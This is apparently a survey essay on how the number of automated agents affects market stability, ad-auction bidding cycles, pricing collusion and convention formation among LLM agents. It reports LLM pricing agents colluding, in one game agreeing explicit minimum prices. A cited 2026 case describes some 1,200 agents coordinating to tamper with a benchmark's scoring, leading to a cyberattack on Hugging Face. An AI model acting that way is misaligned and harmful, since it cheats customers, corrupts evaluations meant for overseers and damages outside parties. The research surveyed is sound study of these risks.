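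Brogaard and Garriott set out to test theories which predict that liquidity falls as fast traders become more numerous. One reason to expect this is that when news makes a market maker's posted price out of date, the market maker has to cancel it before somebody else trades on it. If *n* equally fast traders race, including the market maker, the market maker wins one race in *n* on average, so its chance of losing is zero with no rivals, 50% with one and 91% with ten. Market makers could be expected to widen their spreads to cover these losses.

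Brogaard and Garriott suggest that spreads narrowed because fast traders compete on quantity. If each firm offers to trade only a limited amount, a new entrant adds to the total on offer and pushes the spread down. In the simplest textbook model of such competition, the profit margin with *n* firms is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1). It falls by a third when a second firm joins the first, but by only a twelfth when an eleventh joins ten others. An earlier version of the study, by Brogaard, Garriott and Pomeranets, did find that earlier entries had larger effects, and also that entry reduced the profits of fast trading.

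The two studies may disagree partly because Alpha was a new exchange with room to catch up with Toronto, while the Swedish shares already had an established market. Some of Alpha's liquidity may also have moved there from Toronto, in which case Alpha's spreads overstate what traders gained across the two markets.

The kind of entrant probably matters too. The earlier Canadian version separated passive entrants, which mainly post offers, from aggressive ones, which mainly accept them. Existing firms' spreads narrowed after passive firms entered, while the main effect of aggressive entry was that existing firms' orders predicted price changes less well. In Sweden, competition made fast traders more aggressive.

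The outcomes also differ, since the main Canadian results concern trading costs and the Swedish ones include short-term volatility. More fast traders could make small trades cheaper and also make prices less steady from minute to minute.

The tick-size reform Breckenfelder uses gives the Swedish study a stronger basis for claims about cause, but the study mainly compares having competition with having none. The Canadian study follows a longer series of entries, so it gives better evidence of how the effect changes as firms are added. The benefit seems to shrink with each new firm. Neither study measures how the probability of a large crash changes with the number of fast traders. Even 11 is not a large number of agents, though few markets have many more. A Bank of Canada presentation (2017) shows that no more than eight fast traders were active on an average day in the main Canadian government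 bond future between 2008 and early 2016.

### Extreme moves and speed races

Whether fast traders calm or worsen an extreme price move may depend on how many stocks are moving at once. In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues examined the largest ten-second price changes on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. When a single stock moved sharply, fast traders on balance supplied liquidity, buying as others sold and selling as others bought, but they took more liquidity than they supplied when several stocks moved sharply at the same time. The researchers found little evidence that fast traders caused the extreme moves.

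Risk limits are a plausible explanation. A firm that trades hundreds of stocks can buy one that is falling without exceeding its limits. If they all fall together, the firm reaches its limits everywhere, and so do its competitors. More fast traders could therefore make disturbances in single stocks smaller without adding much protection against a market-wide one like the flash crash.

Competition for speed creates a different problem, because speed helps only a trader who is faster than the others. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), studied nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, the messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Traders raced about once a minute in a typical large company's shares, and the winner often beat the next trader by only 5 to 10 millionths of a second.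 Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

Most races were worth very little, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together they cost investors about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Faster trading does not remove the opportunities for profit. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied brief price gaps between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. The median duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per contract hardly changed.

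If *n* traders race for one offer, *n* − 1 of them fail, so failed attempts per race grow almost in proportion to the number of racers while the prize stays the same. Trading bots on blockchains produce failed attempts for a similar reason. But neither study of speed races varied the number of firms.

Traders can also disagree about the current price because information reaches them at different times. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of trading in shares of the oil company Suncor on an ordinary day. Prices differed between exchanges at the same instant, and reports of trades reached the wider market after varying delays, often in batches.

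### Circuit breakers and batch auctions

Circuit breakers pause or restrict trading after a large price move. American exchanges added a system called limit up–limit down after the flash crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates a version in which a price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

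A trading pause damps the cycle in which each program reacts to the last one's trades, because it interrupts those reactions and gives slower buyers time to arrive. It works only if those buyers come. After the five-second pause in 2010, the E-mini recovered, while many individual shares kept falling because their markets were still open.

Pauses in many separate markets can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, the American system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, by the SEC staff's count. Arbitrage between a fund and the shares it holds is difficult if traders cannot buy or sell some of them.

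Traders may also rush to sell before a halt they can see coming. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, prices hit the first limit, then the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the system after four days of trading. The market might have fallen sharply anyway, so the episode does not prove that the rule made the falls worse.

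Batch auctions are meant to slow the competition all the time rather than only in an emergency. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. Two traders who respond to the same news a millionth of a second apart would usually land in the same batch, so the one with the better price would win. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating speed races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%.

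That estimate comes from a market without batch auctions. In a laboratory test reported in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Aldrich and López Vargas had people direct trading programs with and without batch auctions. With the auctions, participants spent less on speed and exploited outdated prices less often. Trading costs were also lower and spreads steadier. Batch auctions would not prevent every crash, since a large enough sale can still exceed what buyers want near the current price.

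### LLM traders

Researchers have begun to vary the share of trading done by LLM agents. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. The researchers started with traders who bought and sold at random, replaced them in steps with LLM agents until none were left, and measured how far the price strayed from the true value.

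With accurate information, the price tracked the true value more closely as the share of LLM agents rose. This improvement was easy to achieve because every LLM agent received an estimate of the true value and replaced a trader who had no information. When LLM agents did all the trading, the average error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The differences depended on how strongly each model traded in response to a gap between price and value.

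The result reversed when every agent read the same misleading commentary, eight messages per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The price error grew with the share of LLM agents, and when they did all the trading, it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, whereas every order by all three models had done so with neutral commentary.

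The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the harm came from agents following instructions. Real traders would rarely all receive the same false message in every round. Still, the experiment shows how a larger proportion of similar agents can correct a price or distort it, depending on the information they share.

In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the parts of their decisions that the gap between price and value did not explain. These parts were more alike in pairs of more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half the variance, because correlated decisions, like correlated demand in a large population, do not even out. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the evidence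 is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

The market simulation varied the share of traders that were LLM agents, not the total number of traders. It also divided the effect of all orders by the number of traders, so doubling every group would leave the average pressure on the price about the same. Ross and colleagues say the effect of population size still needs testing. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes simultaneous selling by similar LLM agents as a plausible risk.

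*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in simpler auction markets, where buyers and sellers both make offers, prices approached the competitive level less reliably among LLM agents than among people. Model families differed considerably, which might make their mistakes less likely to coincide.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* models a crash that begins outside the agents, with a program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 730 a second. Traders who act on the asset's value buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below it. Their buying matches the selling only once the price is about $9.20 too low, which fits the 9.2% fall in the simulation if the asset is worth about $100. By the same arithmetic, a deeper market with twice as many of these buyers would fall about half as far.

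The simulation also tests a limit of 300 shares on each LLM agent's position. If 100 agents sold their full positions during the crash, they would add 30,000 shares, or about 14% of the original sale. A thousand agents under the same limit could add 300,000 shares, more than the original sale. To hold the total down as the number of agents grows, an exchange or regulator would have to limit their combined position or lower the limit for each agent.

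## Bidding and pricing: ad auctions and automated sellers

Programs that bid for advertising space can react to one another until prices swing for no outside reason, much as trading programs can. Such a cycle can occur with only two bidders. Programs that set retail prices can collude, keeping prices steady above the competitive level. Collusion is one of the few interaction failures that economists expect to become rarer as more sellers join the market.

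### Bids that climb and collapse

Search engines auction the advertising positions on their results pages. GoTo, later renamed Overture and bought by Yahoo in 2003, introduced auctions for individual search terms in 1997. Each advertiser bid an amount per click. The highest bidder got the top position, the next highest got the second, and each paid its own bid whenever a user clicked its ad. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and many used software to do it.

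*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2005) gives an example with two ad positions and three bidders. The top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. A click is worth $10 to bidder 1, $4 to bidder 2 and $2 to bidder 3. Bidder 2 bids $2.01, just enough to keep bidder 3 off the page. Bidder 1 then needs to bid only $2.02 to win the top position, bidder 2 responds with $2.03, and the bids keep rising a cent at a time.

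The same numbers show where the climb ends. Bidder 2 can always retreat to the second position at $2.01, so it fights for the top only while that pays better:

| Bidder 2's position and bid | Calculation | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Top, at $2.03 | 200 × $1.97 | $394 |
| Top, at $2.99 | 200 × $1.01 | $202 |
| Top, at $3.01 | 200 × $0.99 | $198 |
| Second, at $2.01 | 100 × $1.99 | $199 |

Once bidder 1 has bid $3.00, bidder 2 drops back to $2.01. Bidder 1 follows it down to $2.02, and the climb starts again.

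The cycle wastes value because bidder 2 holds the top position half the time. The clicks are worth $2,400 an hour to the two advertisers when bidder 1 is on top, but only $1,800 when bidder 2 is. Bidder 3 affects the cycle only by setting its floor. If bidder 3 left and the minimum bid were 5 cents, the other two would climb from 5 cents to about $2.02 before their bids collapsed.

### What the cycles cost

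Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, obtained every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. For most keywords, most of the time, bids rose slowly and then dropped suddenly in a sawtooth pattern. Overture's own bidding software made this pattern worse. The software raised an advertiser's bid by a cent whenever a rival overtook it, up to a maximum the advertiser had set, and cut the bid whenever a lower one would keep the same position.

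To estimate the lost revenue, Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's income with what a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction would have earned. In a VCG auction, each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence, so a bidder does best by bidding its true value. They could not observe true values, so they used each advertiser's highest bid in a given week instead.

| VCG revenue divided by actual revenue | All keywords | Keywords with 10 or more bidders on average |
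|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 1.07 |

Cycling seems to have cost Overture at least 7% of its revenue on popular keywords, but on most keywords the other auction would apparently have earned less than Overture's.

This looks like a failure that appears only above a certain density of bidders, but the method may have produced part of the pattern. An advertiser's highest bid can understate what a click is worth to it, probably most where few rivals push it to bid more, so the VCG estimates for keywords with few bidders may be too low. Keywords with many bidders may also differ from those with few in other ways, and nobody varied the number of bidders on a single keyword.

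Revenue is also a poor measure of the harm, because advertisers may save what the search engine loses. Misplaced ads are a clearer loss. Edelman and Ostrovsky note that the bidder that values the top position most holds it even less of the time when more than two bidders compete for it.

### Second-price rules

Google changed the payment rule in February 2002. Under its "generalized second-price" auction, each advertiser pays the next-highest bid plus a small increment, usually a cent. In the example, all three advertisers can bid their true values, with bidder 1 paying $4.01 a click and bidder 2 paying $2.01. Bidder 1 saves nothing by cutting its bid from $10 to $5, because its price depends on bidder 2's bid. The search engine collects about $1,000 an hour, up from an average of roughly $750 during the cycle. Overture later adopted the same rule.

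Rankings still shifted. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search terms about every seven minutes for 12 days. The median stay on top was 14 minutes on both Google and Yahoo, which seems too short to reflect changes in what a click was worth. But this median exaggerates the instability. In the Google results they print for "arthritis", one ad was on top about 98% of the time, while a rival repeatedly displaced it for a few minutes. They also had no bid data, so they could not confirm that the changes came from cycling.

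The second-price rule did not always make honest bidding the best strategy. Suppose the second position received 160 clicks an hour instead of 100. Bidder 1 would make 200 × $6 = $1,200 at the top but 160 × $8 = $1,280 in second place, so it would do better to bid less than bidder 2. In historical data for several keywords, Athey and Nekipelov found that advertisers had strong reasons to understate their demand. Some had stronger reasons than others, so positions did not always go to the advertisers that valued them most.

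Edelman and Ostrovsky also considered limiting advertisers to a few bid changes a day, a form of damping. They doubted that the limit would end strategic bidding, and warned that it could delay responses to real changes in the market or even help advertisers collude.

### Bidders that steer towards a target

Advertisers now usually give a program a goal, such as a budget or a minimum return on spending, and let it choose the bids. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) models programs that aim for at least a dollar of value per dollar spent. Each program multiplies its estimate of every ad's value by a single number, *m*, and bids the result. It raises *m* to win more ads when the ads it wins are worth more than it pays, and lowers *m* when they are worth less.

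Three such programs can drive one another's bids up and down in a cycle. In the researchers' example, each program has a favourite ad and also bids on the next program's favourite, with the third program followed by the first. If program 1 raises its bids, program 2 pays more for its favourite, misses its target and lowers its bids. Program 3's favourite then becomes cheaper, so program 3 bids more, which makes program 1's favourite more expensive. Program 1 then lowers its bids, and the sequence repeats with the rises and falls swapped.

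Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, extended the analysis to programs that adjust in separate steps rather than continuously. The main results of the two papers are a mixture of proofs and simulations:

| Bidding programs | Auction and adjustment | What can happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second-price with minimum prices, large steps | Chaos | Proof |
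| 2 | Second-price, continuous | Bids always settle | Proof |
| 2 | Second-price, large steps | Chaos | Proof |
| 3 or 5 in a ring | Second-price, continuous | Endless cycle | Simulation |
| 4 in a ring | Second-price, continuous | Bids settle in one of two patterns | Simulation |
| 9 in three linked rings | Second-price, continuous | Movement that never exactly repeats | Simulation |
| Any number | Winners pay their own bids, continuous | Bids always settle | Proof |

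More bidders do not always mean less stability. A ring of four can settle with high and low bidders alternating around the ring, but a ring of three or five cannot. The same is true of rings of networks whose routing preferences conflict.

How fast bidders adjust can matter more than how many there are. In the simplest case that Anagnostides and colleagues study, two programs start alike and each changes *m* to *m* × e^(η(2 − *m*)), where η sets how strongly they react. If η is below 1, an *m* that starts near 2 settles at 2. At η of about 1.1, *m* alternates between 1 and 3, and from about 1.6 it can move chaotically. If the programs never bid below their true values, the chaos disappears, but *m* still alternates between two levels.

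The payment rule has the opposite effect from the one it had in 2002. If winners pay their own bids, a program with *m* above 1 pays more than the value of every ad it wins, so it lowers *m* to 1 whatever the other programs do. But the advertiser then pays exactly what each ad is worth to it, so it may do better with the kind of program that produced the original cycles, which bids less and reacts to its rivals.

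Both papers describe what can happen in constructed markets, where each program knows the value of every ad and the same ads are on sale in every round. Nobody has published measurements of how often such cycles occur on a real advertising platform, or of whether they become more common as more advertisers join.

### Why more sellers should make collusion harder

Suppose that *n* identical shops charge the monopoly price and share the profit equally, so each earns 1/*n* of it per period. A shop that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a dollar in the next period is worth δ dollars today, keeping the high price is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 1. Collusion therefore pays only if

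δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold rises from 0.5 for two sellers to 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Adding sellers makes cheating more tempting because each one's share of the collusive profit shrinks.

Programs may easily meet this condition. If they change prices every few minutes, the next period is so close that δ is almost 1, and even a hundred sellers, for whom the threshold is 0.99, could in principle sustain high prices. However, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that the theory identifies the outcomes sellers can sustain but does not predict which one they will reach.

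### Learning programs with two, three and four sellers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would learn to charge high prices. Each program chose from 15 prices and stored the prices that all the programs had charged in the previous period. For every combination of those past prices, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit from charging each price next. It began by choosing at random and gradually switched to the prices with the highest estimates. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%).

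| Sellers | Estimates each program must learn | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 85% |
| 3 | About 50,000 | 64% |
| 4 | Over 750,000 | 56% |

The sellers had learned to punish price cuts, so the high prices were not just a failure to learn. When the researchers forced one of two sellers to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. This punishment made the initial cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

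Profits fell as sellers were added, but part of the fall came from the experiment's design. Each extra seller multiplied the number of estimates by about 15 while the amount of experimentation stayed the same, so programs in larger markets had learned less. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to experiment and adjusted their learning rate, the profit gain rose to nearly 75%, which removed about half the difference between two sellers and three.

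The most common objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. However, what a program learns with one rival carries over poorly to another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

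Another objection is that real markets are less orderly than the main experiment, in which the programs were identical and demand was steady. Collusion persisted despite differences in cost and random changes in demand, but the profit gain fell below 60% when one seller entered and left the market at random.

The type of program also matters. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other standard learning programs in all 28 possible combinations, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairs had reached competitive prices. Calvano and colleagues' programs still achieved a profit gain of more than 77% when their products were perfect substitutes, so the kind of market does not seem to explain the whole difference. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices, and some took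 several million.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might adopt software because its local market is changing, which would distort a simple comparison, so they used decisions at the brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

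In a working-paper version of their study, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting pricing software raised gas stations' profit margins by 9% on average, with increases only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. If the software simply set better prices, it should have helped a station even when its rival did not use it, so the results suggest that the software weakened competition.

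In these markets the number of sellers stayed the same while the share using software grew, and the harm appeared only when that share reached 100%. If the same rule held in larger markets and each station adopted independently, the proportion of affected markets would be:

| Stations using software | Markets with 2 stations | Markets with 3 | Markets with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
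| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |

Extra competitors would protect customers well while few sellers use the pricing software, but much less once nearly all of them do. In practice, stations do not adopt it independently, because one headquarters may decide for many of them.

Human decisions can also link prices to adoption. Harrington (2024) analyses markets in which companies adopt pricing software from the same outside developer. The adopters' average price rises with the number of adopters if the companies coordinate their decisions to adopt, but does not depend on that number if each company decides alone.

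### LLM sellers from two to five

The objection about training time applies less to LLM agents. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), agents given a short instruction to maximise profit reach prices above the competitive level within a few dozen periods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the usual experiment. In each period, every agent sets a price, then sees all the prices and its own sales and profit. Each agent also has a way to carry its plans into the next period, because the model otherwise retains nothing between periods.

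*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested markets with two to five sellers, running each market ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. The sellers all ran the same open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and could not communicate. The last column below is an estimate that assumes demand follows the formula in Calvano and colleagues' study, which gives the same benchmark prices for two sellers.

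| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds until prices settled | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 | About 70% |
| 3 | 36% | 208 | About 80% |
| 4 | 11% | 542 | About 20% |
| 5 | 3% | Not within 1,000 | About 5% |

Collusion weakened in larger markets, but not steadily. Adding a third seller raised the percentage, partly because it lowered the competitive price and raised the monopoly price, which widened the gap between them. Most of the drop came with the fourth seller. Since coordination also took longer in larger markets, five sellers might still have reached high prices given more than 1,000 rounds.

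Markets with four sellers can still converge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested four-seller markets using low-cost models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Markets with two OpenAI models never converged, but mixtures of the other three companies' models converged as reliably as four copies of one model. Because every market had four sellers, the study shows that the limit on the number of sellers depends on the model, but not what the limit is for each model.

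Different models can price very differently even with only two sellers. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in more than 98% of rounds. Sellers running the small open model Llama-3.1 8B priced below cost for most of their runs under one of the two prompts.

### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

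The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of collusion. The price matching is harder to interpret, because identical sellers would also charge identical prices under perfect competition. Matching indicates collusion only if the matched price was well above the wholesale price, and Anthropic does not report the matched price. Anthropic also does not report results separately for three and eight agents, so the game does not show whether collusion was weaker with more sellers.

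A private channel between sellers could make their number matter less. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, agents had to infer one another's intentions from prices, which becomes harder with each extra seller. If one agent can propose a minimum price to all the others, eight sellers may find a common price almost as easily as three, though each would still have an incentive to undercut it. No published study has tested this directly by running the same current model with and without a channel at several market sizes.

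### Information, variety and warnings

Hiding rivals' prices seems to limit collusion. In one of Keppo and colleagues' two-seller markets, only one agent could see the other's past prices, and prices rose 7% above the competitive level instead of 22%. Bichler and colleagues found something similar with pairs of LLM agents. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and periodically assigned probabilities to a range of prices, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Further tests suggested that the information mattered more than how the agents set prices.

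This remedy is hard to apply in shops, because customers need to see prices and rival sellers can see them too. It is more practical for data that customers never see, such as information companies share through a common software supplier.

Mixing different kinds of agents gives less reliable protection. Keppo and colleagues paired an LLM agent with a simple learning program of the type Calvano and colleagues used, and prices stayed within 2% to 8% of the competitive level. But when they paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the larger model led on price, the smaller one followed, and prices remained 21% above the competitive level.

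A mixed market can also produce price cycles. In some of Bichler and colleagues' pairings, one LLM agent held a high price while the other learned to sell just below it. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, then returned to the high price. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep their prices above cost.

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions, but Huang and colleagues found that warnings often failed to stop sellers that gained from high prices and faced no enforcement. An auditor would need to know what each agent can see and how often it sets a price, as well as its prompt, because Bichler and colleagues' agents reached different prices under different arrangements of data and decisions.

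## Agreement and cooperation in large groups of LLM agents

Customers don't want sellers to collude, but more often people want agents to agree, for example on a file format, a meeting time or a limit on how much each takes from a shared resource. As a group grows, it can become more likely to reach agreement but also more likely to agree on something harmful, so a test that checks only whether agents agree can make a large group look safer than it is.

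### The naming game

The naming game models how a population settles on a shared word without a leader. In the classical version, each agent keeps a list of words for an object. Two agents meet at random, and one offers the other a word from its list. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), which reports experiments with people, describes three phases in which agents invent words, the words spread, and one word displaces the rest. Larger populations have more rival words in circulation. According to *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (2017), the maximum number of words each agent must remember grows with the square root of the population.

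*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game for language models. When two agents meet, each picks one of two words, such as "man" or "woman". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents see only their own last five meetings and are not told that they belong to a population.

The study, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 with 11 pairs of words. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that populations ranged from two agents to a million. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate agents rather than running a million live models. This was feasible because an agent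 that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories. The simulations closely matched tests with live models.

### From two agents to a million

Nearly all populations reached agreement at every size, but the word they agreed on was more predictable in larger ones. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the smallest of four populations settled on "African" in 63% of runs and the largest did so every time. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

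Early luck affects small groups more than large ones. If ten agents with no preference each pick one of two words, one word gets seven or more picks about a third of the time. Among 1,000 such agents, the leading word rarely gets more than 55%. Because chance seldom gives either word a large early lead in a large population, the outcome depends on how the agents' model responds to mixed experiences. A slight tendency in the model can decide the result among 10,000 agents, though luck often hides it among ten.

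Small tests can also give the opposite result from larger ones. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in populations of six or more. Results also differed between models. Agents started with almost the same preference between "her" and "his" whichever of the four models they ran, but QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her" and populations of the other two models settled on "his".

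Increasing the population size prevented agreement in two of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. Large Llama populations often failed to settle on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".

Agents still coordinate successfully when the winning word is predictable, because either word earns the same points. A predictable winner becomes harmful if the choice affects other people, for instance if agents that screen job applications settle on a prejudiced rule. Quadir notes that the researchers measured a gap between individual and group preferences, not a departure from human values.

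Larger populations can reach agreement without more meetings per agent. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), most groups of 24 agents agreed on one of ten names within 15 rounds, and larger populations took about as many rounds. Each round has as many meetings as there are agents, so the total number of meetings grew roughly in proportion to the population. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports slightly more failures in larger populations of simpler neural networks that learned to name things. With the same amount of practice per agent, failures rose from 1% of interactions among 10 agents to 4% among 1,000.

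### Who meets whom

In the studies of LLM agents above, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with fixed partners. Three of the four models generally agreed more slowly when each agent had only four partners than when everyone could meet, and in the worst case QwQ took 12 times as long. With 16 partners, QwQ never took more than 1.8 times as long.

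A sparse network sometimes changed which word the agents agreed on. When any two GPT-4o agents could meet, at least 95% of runs ended on "she" rather than "he". When each agent had only four partners, 71% of runs with 1,000 agents ended on "he", as did every run with 100,000. Both results became more certain as the number of agents grew.

An established convention can also change if enough agents insist on an alternative. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the share of agents needed settles at a stable value as the population grows, so the number needed rises in proportion to the population. The share depends heavily on how well connected the insistent agents are. Passaro and colleagues tested networks of 10,000 agents in which a few had far more links than the rest. The median share was 3% when the insistent agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones and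 35% when they held the least connected. Attackers who can reach the best-connected positions therefore need far fewer insistent agents, which removes much of the protection a large population would otherwise provide.

### Agents that see everyone's choice

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) started each agent with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's options and chose again. They had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

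Most models tended to follow the majority. Let *m* be the share of agents with the first option minus the share with the second. An agent chose the first option with a probability close to:

P(*m*) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

The majority force, β, is zero for an agent that chooses at random and large for one that almost always joins the majority. No lasting majority forms if β is below 1, and full agreement requires a higher value that rises with the size of the group. If β is 2, an agent in a unanimous group still picks the other option about 1.8% of the time, which means an average of about 0.5 dissenters in a group of 30 and 18 in a group of 1,000. For everyone to agree, β has to be at least about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

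In most models, β also fell as groups grew. Llama 3 70B groups stopped reaching full agreement at about 30 agents, GPT-4o groups at about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo groups at about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups still reached full agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size in the study. Above a model's limit, the expected time to agree grows exponentially with the number of agents.

These limits may reflect older models' difficulty with long lists. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found that β stopped falling for GPT-4o when the prompt included a count of each option. Claude Opus 4.8 read the lists without error and showed no limit. However, De Marzo and colleagues found that list length made little difference in plain counting tasks, and GPT-4o also handled long lists when Itkin asked only which option was more common. The difficulty seems to arise when a model must read the list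 and make its own choice in one step.

Itkin also concludes that DeepSeek has no limit, because its β stayed at about 1.9. By De Marzo and colleagues' stricter test, a β of about 1.9 is enough for full agreement only up to about 45 agents. In larger groups, the formula predicts a stable majority of about 97%. That may be enough to settle on a shared file format, but not for a decision that needs everyone's consent.

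More reliable agreement isn't always safer. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says that individually aligned agents can settle into misaligned states purely through conformity. The experiment could not test this, because neither option was better than the other. Passaro and colleagues cite a case from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised joint projects to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The case shows that a large group can coordinate on something harmful, but not whether a group of 12 would have done the same.

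### Reaching a decision by message

Agents that explain their choices to one another can still fail to agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number and asked the group to agree on one of those numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer its own number, and all of them could read every proposal. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. If each agent had the same independent chance of holding out at both group sizes, groups of 16 would have succeeded in only about 5% of runs. The failure rate rose with group size, but much more slowly than the number of agents.

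The choice of model made a bigger difference. Groups running Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Mentioning that saboteurs might be present cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. Actual saboteurs mostly prevented agreement rather than steering groups to a wrong number. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that standard consensus filters restored agreement where prompted agents failed. These filters are ordinary code that typically discards the most extreme proposals before combining the rest.

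*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM agents on five problems in which they could message only their neighbours. In one, the network had to elect a single leader, and in another, agents had to choose roles so that no two neighbours had the same one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell steadily as networks grew from 20 agents to 100, and was close to zero at 100. A run counted as a success only if the whole network met the requirements, so a score near zero does not mean that most agents failed. If each of 100 agents independently had a 97% chance of being right, only about 5% of runs would succeed.

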